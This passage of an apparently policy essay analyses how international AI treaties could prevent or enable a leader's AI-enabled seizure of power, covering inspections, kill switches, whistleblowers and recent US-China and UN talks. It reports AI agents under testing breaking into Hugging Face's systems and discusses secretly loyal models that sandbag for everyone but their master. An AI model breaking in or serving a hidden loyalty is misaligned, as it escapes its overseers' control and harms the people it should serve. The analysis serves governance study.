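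q ≥ (1 + g)/9.

When g is 8, the leader holds back only if certain that the rival will too. Above 8, the leader races even with that certainty, so better verification of the rival cannot change the decision. The country would still be better off with restraint at any q above 11 percent.

The result changes if lawmakers would accept the secrecy and emergency powers only while the rival is racing, so that the leader can collect the private gain only then. The threshold becomes (1 + g)/(9 + g).

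| Leader's private gain (g) | Required q if any race brings the gain | Required q if the gain depends on a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 27% |
| 5 | 67% | 43% |
| 8 | 100% | 53% |

An agreement is much more likely to hold where domestic institutions would refuse to support an AI race if there were no foreign competitor. Where they would give the leader the same powers anyway, the agreement has to directly reduce what the leader personally gains from racing, for example by making it harder to use the resulting AI against domestic opponents.

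### How an agreement could raise the risk

Concentrating chips in a few places makes them easier to inspect, but also easier for a ruler to seize. Under the draft treaty, each government would have to list the locations of its clusters and the number and type of their chips, and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and companies could still rent computing power from one another. But a ruler who had the list would know which facilities to occupy, and opponents could not lawfully keep a large unregistered cluster.

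The treaty would also widen the executive's powers. Each country would need an agency to keep track of AI researchers, explain which research was illegal and punish those who did it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. These researchers are among the people most likely to notice a secret loyalty in an AI system. A president could threaten them with prosecution for prohibited research, and secrecy rules could make it hard for them to defend themselves in public.

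Scher and colleagues accept that rulers could abuse these powers but think an unrestricted race is more dangerous. They point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants, controls exports and restricts some nuclear research. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international controls as safeguards. But no article of their draft requires a court or legislature to supervise the new agency.

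Promises of non-interference could protect whoever takes control. The draft treaty forbids states from using its enforcement powers as a pretext for regime change. This rule is reasonable, since Russia used its guarantee of the Polish constitution to dominate Poland. But a president who seized power and kept to the treaty's limits on AI would be entitled to its protection. He would also inherit his country's seat and veto on the governing council, and its share of the inspectors' information.

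Under the draft treaty, a special inspection of a suspected site requires the agreement of both the United States and China, so either government can block one on its own territory. This veto would be especially useful to a US leader trying to seize power. China could still use its own intelligence and the permanent monitors at registered sites, but those monitors would be looking for illegal training. Expelling them would break the treaty and might provoke sabotage, so he would be safer leaving them in place and using models they had no authority to examine.

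### Equal states and a world government

Many proposals are meant to keep the leading states at a similar level in AI so that none can dominate the others, but this does not limit the concentration of power within each state. If the American and Chinese leaders had equally good AI, each could still use it to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

States with equally capable systems could also still compete in how they use them. A government that lets machines make decisions quickly may grow or arm faster than one that waits for its parliament. Each state would then feel pressure to remove people who slow it down. This is part of the case for the shared compute body, which would control how states use AI as well as how capable their models are.

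Equality between rival powers still limits what a plotter can win. A plotter who took over one of two equal powers would not control the world, and people at home might get help or comparable AI from the other power. A joint project with a large lead would weaken that outside check.

Forethought is concerned that such a project could become a world government without anyone formally creating one. In its view, the first group to build AGI would have to decide whom the AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is to give the project's board the final say. If the AGI then improved itself into superintelligence very quickly, the board could command more economic and military power than all outside governments combined. The board might share that power, but nobody could force it to.

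Having several governments in a joint AI project would make it harder for one of them to turn it into a dictatorship. But it would leave fewer governments outside to resist the project, and its members might control the whole supply chain for advanced chips. Forethought considers the tradeoff worthwhile if a world government is a serious possibility. It recommends that the arrangement have a fixed end date, and that members promise to share benefits with outsiders and respect their sovereignty. It also recommends fixed voting shares, because a country that could rapidly create digital citizens might otherwise outvote the rest.

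A seizure of power in Washington would be especially dangerous to MacAskill's project because the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. A president who had escaped domestic limits could make all ordinary decisions alone. The other founders could block major decisions, but they could not pass one without American votes. Their main protection would be the kill switches, which would have to work on the half of the computing power located in the United States. If the other founders could shut down only their own half, the president would still have enough computing power to run far more copies of the AI than any domestic opponent could.

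MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches on its chips, and mentions an alternative in which each member owns part of the computing power and can destroy only that part. Splitting the model's weights would help protect against theft, because with a suitable method a few parts reveal nothing about the whole. It would help less once the complete model was running in an American data center, where someone who controlled the building might be able to copy it.

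### Clauses against a seizure

None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles deals with a seizure of power. Negotiators could add clauses on this without asking foreign governments to guarantee a whole constitution.

Inspections would have to cover internal use, including who inside a company or government can use the best models, how much computing power each group gets, and what standing instructions the models follow. Inspectors should also compare the internal model with the version customers receive, because a secretly loyal model might do worse work for everyone except whoever it is loyal to. The draft treaty already lets inspectors rerun a declared task to check that the operator described it truthfully, and they could check records of internal use the same way.

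In the game of trust, such inspections would reduce the leader's private gain. If they had a 60 percent chance of preventing the leader from using the AI against domestic opponents, the expected gain would fall from 8 to 3.2, and the required q would fall from 100 to 47 percent.

Governments would resist opening records of internal AI use to inspectors because the records contain military and commercial secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a state's defenses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian uses and the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Both conditions might hold for a project to build superintelligence, but neither holds for AI used in police work and administration.

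One compromise would divide the work between foreign and domestic inspectors. Domestic inspectors, answerable to the legislature, would read the detailed records. Foreign inspectors would check that the domestic inspectors had full access and that their reports reached the legislature. This would reveal fewer secrets to rivals and make a warning less likely to look like foreign propaganda. It would fail if the leader already controlled the legislature.

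A second clause could require consent from more than one branch of government before a project removed a safeguard, gave AI control of weapons or changed whose orders a model followed. The same rule should cover leaving the agreement. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal but does not specify who within the state must approve it. President Trump took the United States out of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers can at least try to prevent such withdrawals, as Congress did in 2023 when it passed a law forbidding presidents to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress.

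Such a rule would do little in China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature. Even in a democracy, a ruler could force the legislature to consent, as Gustav III did when he surrounded the Swedish parliament with troops. A technical lock would make the rule harder to evade. It might keep a model's safeguards on unless officials from two branches entered separate codes. The lock would have to be installed before a crisis, and plotters could still threaten the officials who held the codes.

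Staff need a safe way to report a plot. The draft treaty's whistleblower protections are unusually strong. They forbid retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that would prevent reporting, and offer asylum to informants and their families. But they only cover reports of treaty violations and of activities that seriously risk human extinction. An engineer who discovered that a model the treaty permits secretly obeyed the president would not clearly qualify. Extending the protections to reports of attempts to give a model a hidden or unlawful loyalty would cover that engineer.

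An engineer who reported to China could look like a spy, so the clause should also protect reports to the legislature and courts. The draft lets officials from a researcher's own country attend interviews with inspectors, which could frighten someone who wanted to accuse that government, so private interviews would be safer. Staff reports will also become less useful if AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will be left to notice anything wrong.

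The agreement should also have rules for what happens after a seizure. If it ended, the other states might start racing at the most dangerous moment, but if it continued unchanged, the new ruler would keep its benefits. Negotiators could keep inspections and limits on AI in force while withholding the country's votes, new chips and access to shared models until its lawful institutions were working again.

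A suspension clause would need a way to determine that a seizure had taken place without giving the accused government a veto. The guarantees for Poland and Cyprus failed partly because a single guarantor could make such decisions alone. A better clause would name a few events that outsiders can verify, such as soldiers preventing a legislature from meeting. It would require several states to agree that a seizure had occurred, and it would specify the conditions for ending the suspension. A gradual self-coup might still involve none of the listed events.

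Sitting leaders would have to accept these clauses. A president has good reason to support searches for secret loyalties planted in AI by generals, company executives or foreign spies, but much less reason to support limits on AI that openly obeys him. The African Union has been much firmer against coups than against presidents who extend their own rule, and an AI agreement negotiated by heads of government could easily repeat that pattern.

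### US-China talks and the UN process in late 2026

Governments are not yet choosing between these clauses. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The next round was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

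The White House called the US-China talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). None of the published terms limits AI development, provides for inspections or mentions domestic seizures of power.

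Trump seemed less worried about AI than Xi. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control. Xi's condition would not rule out an AI-enabled seizure of power, since an army of machines that obeyed one dictator would still be under human control.

The incident channel could help to a limited extent by letting one government ask about strange activity in the other's military AI during a constitutional crisis before assuming an attack. But the officials who answered might belong to the group seizing power, which would give them a strong reason to describe the activity as routine.

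The United Nations process includes many more countries but has less authority. Governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for two days in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026). Governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). By November, new co-chairs were planning a second dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

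The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 independent experts. Its preliminary report, released on July 1, covers seven areas, including one on human rights, information and democracy (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). That area could include the use of AI to seize power, but the published list of topics does not mention it.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts by itself. A secretly loyal system that reliably obeyed its master would not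 meet this definition, even if everyone else could no longer stop it.

The panel's recommendations could still help against seizures. The panel cites incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, and says AI will also need new safeguards. Inspectors searching for hidden goals that a model had developed by itself might also find one that a person had planted. They would be more likely to find it if they were instructed to check whom the model served.
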